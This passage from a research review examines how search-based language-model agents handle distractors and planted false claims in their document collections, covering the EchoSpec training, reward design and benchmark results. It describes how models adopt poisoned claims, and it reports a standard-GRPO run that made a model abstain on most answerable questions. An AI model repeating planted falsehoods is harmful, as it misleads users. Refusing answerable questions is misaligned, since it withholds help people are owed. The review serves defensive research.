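2. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the text it finds helpful into a marked section.
3. A judge model compares this section with the real hint and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The model also receives the usual reward for a correct final answer.
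5. GRPO then favors the attempts with the higher combined reward.

The second reward can help the model learn when all its attempts earn the same outcome reward. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, but only two identify the hint, while the others answer from memory or guess. With outcome reward alone, all four score the same and the model learns nothing. Adding the second reward with equal weight makes the scores 2, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the first two attempts a weight of +1 and the others −1.

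The table gives the average scores with hard negatives, the most damaging distractors in the main tests. The averages are harmonic means over eleven benchmarks, as before.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome and helpful-text rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

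The combined reward beat the outcome reward alone for every model and every type of distractor, but with hard negatives it added only about 2 points. Most of the gain in the two smaller models came from the outcome reward. The largest published gain, for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be an error. The paper gives an average of 55.5 after training, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, which would make the improvement over the untrained model 25% rather than the published 55%.

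A bigger problem is that some of the untrained scores don't match the benchmark's main results. With hard negatives, untrained Qwen3-4B scored 24.6 here but 32.7 in the main results. Measured against 32.7, the combined reward improved the model by less than one point. Untrained Qwen3-30B scored higher here (41.6) than in the main results (35.0), while the DeepSeek scores agree. The comparison between the two rewards doesn't depend on these baselines, so it is better evidence than the gains over the untrained models.

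Lee and colleagues say that their method involves no trade-off on clean tasks, but their main training results cover only tasks with distractors. The method also needs training questions for which the helpful text is already known. Because the distractors contain useless text rather than planted wrong answers, the results don't show that the trained models would reject a page containing false information.

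### Training the search itself

A model that never finds the true passage needs to get better at searching as well as at reading the results. Yang, Zeng and Li designed *EchoSpec* to train both skills. They start from a question whose answer appears in a known passage, then change the collection in one of five ways. The table shows how these changes would apply to the last step of the perfume question.

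| Change | What the collection contains | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Paraphrased copies of the passage that gives McComb | McComb |
| Inject | The passage, plus short claims that say New Orleans | McComb |
| Consistent | The passage, plus the same short claims with McComb in place of New Orleans | McComb |
| Rewrite | The passage edited to say New Orleans | New Orleans |
| Delete | No passage with the answer | Abstain |

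The short claims have the same wording whether they are true or false, so the model can't learn to reject them by style or by counting copies. It has to find the main passage and follow it. The Rewrite case shows a limit of this rule, because the trained model will follow an editor's correction, as it should, but will also repeat a vandal's falsehood.

Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that the model sometimes produces, and untrained models rarely keep searching after the first false claims. Training therefore begins with a warm-start, in which the model learns to imitate examples. The examples come from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which attempts the questions with a note naming the chain of articles that leads to the answer. For the perfume question, the note would list the pages on Curious and Britney Spears.

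The researchers keep a run only if the larger model retrieves the passage and answers correctly, or abstains after at least three searches when the passage is missing. The model must also search only for article titles that appeared in the question or an earlier search result, and it can't mention the note. They then delete the note from the prompt and fine-tune the smaller model on these runs.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the following rewards:

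- A correct answer earns 1 if the model retrieved the passage and 0.25 if it didn't.
- An abstention earns 1 if the passage is missing and 0 if the question is answerable.
- A wrong answer costs λ, which the researchers set at 0.1.

A separate bonus rewards the model for retrieving the passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it then answers.

These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it answers. With a simple penalty on wrong answers, answering an answerable question beats abstaining when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If a correct answer earns g instead of 1, the condition becomes

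p > λ / (g + λ)

If the model has retrieved the passage, g is 1 and the threshold for λ = 0.1 is still about 9%. Without the passage, g is 0.25 and the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. The bonus for retrieval doesn't affect either threshold because the model receives it whether it answers or abstains.

A threshold of 9% asks for very little caution. But the calculation assumes that the collection contains the answer, and a model that hasn't found the passage can't be sure of that. Let d be the probability that the passage is missing. Abstaining then earns d on average. Even a candidate that is certain to be right whenever the passage exists earns only

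(1 − d) × 0.25 − d × 0.1

which is less than d once d exceeds about 19%. Much of the encouragement to abstain therefore comes from the reward for correct abstentions rather than from the penalty.

The penalty still affects how often the model abstains. In a single run without it, the model abstained on 20.6% of questions with deleted evidence, compared with 39.6% in the matching run with the penalty. The model adopted false claims at nearly the same rate in both runs.

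Standard GRPO would distort these incentives because it subtracts the mean reward and then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. If one of four attempts abstains and three give wrong answers, the rewards are 0, −λ, −λ and −λ, and the abstention gets a weight of +1.73 whatever the value of λ. When Yang, Zeng and Li used standard GRPO with λ = 0.1, the model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They therefore subtract the mean without dividing, which gives the abstention a weight of only +0.075 in this example.

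### How well the search training worked

The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the average exact-match score on seven ordinary question sets with no planted claims.

| Version | Adoption, one copy | Adoption, eight copies | Reach, eight copies | Accuracy, eight copies | Abstention, evidence deleted | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% | 28.8% |
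| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| Exact-match reward | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% | 36.5% |
| *EchoSpec* | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 34.9% |
| *EchoSpec*, with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |

With eight copies, *EchoSpec* roughly halved adoption of the false claim. Results were similar for the other two models, with adoption at 30.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Evidence reach rose to 26–27% for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and to 22.5% for the smallest. On the Flannery question, the trained model found that the architect had worked for Hearst, searched for Hearst and answered 1887.

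Both stages were necessary. Adoption was still 47.2% with the warm-start alone and 69.4% with reinforcement learning alone. The larger teacher also mattered, because adoption was 51.5% when the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own examples.

On ordinary questions, the trained model scored 34.9%, higher than the untrained model but moderately below *Search-R1*'s 38.4%, mainly because it sometimes abstained. On the multi-hop test questions, it abstained on 27.8% when the evidence was available and 37.6% when it was missing. This difference of about 10 points is no larger than that of the best untrained models. After training, Llama distinguished the two cases much better, abstaining on 25.0% when the evidence was available and 52.5% when it was missing.

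The average adoption rate combines two test sets with different results. Qwen3-32B wrote the claims for training and for one test set, where the trained 7-billion-parameter model adopted 19.0% of the false claims with eight copies. Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote the claims for the other set, where adoption was 38.8%. The trained model reached the true passage almost as often on both sets. Most of the gap came from runs that missed the passage, in which adoption was 31.9% on the first set and 57.0% on the second. The model had apparently learned to recognize the training claims partly by their style, even though the true and false versions had matched wording. The 38.8% is therefore the better guide to its performance on new falsehoods, though still well below the untrained model's 60.5% on the same set.

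### Choosing a remedy

A developer should first find out whether the model fails to find the true evidence or fails to use it. The developer can tell these apart by checking the search logs and testing the model with all the evidence supplied at once, as in *DRNoise*. If the model then answers correctly, the problem is in the search. If it still accepts the false claim, better search alone won't help, and the developer should try verification prompts, labels or training that rewards using helpful text.

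Many models have both problems. When Yang, Zeng and Li forced *Search-R1* to search at least three times, it retrieved the true passage in 29.5% of runs with eight copies, slightly more often than *EchoSpec*. It still adopted the false claim on 55.5% of questions, almost twice as often as *EchoSpec*. Increasing the number of passages per search from three to five wasn't enough either. It raised *Search-R1*'s reach only from 13.3% to 14.5%, while *EchoSpec*'s rose from 25.8% to 34.8%. The extra results helped most when the model wrote queries that could find the passage.

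The benefit of rejecting bad evidence also depends on how well the model answers without it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that simple repairs, such as searching again to verify a result, often left the agent with its own earlier answer. The no-evidence baseline can be used to estimate how good that answer will be. On HotpotQA, a perfect filter that removed every off-target page and left nothing in its place would raise GPT-4o from 2.8 F1 to about 52.7, but Qwen2.5-3B from 0.3 to only 11.4. GPT-4o would often be right without the pages, so the filter alone is worthwhile. Qwen2.5-3B would still answer wrongly in most cases, so it also needs a better source to search or permission to abstain.
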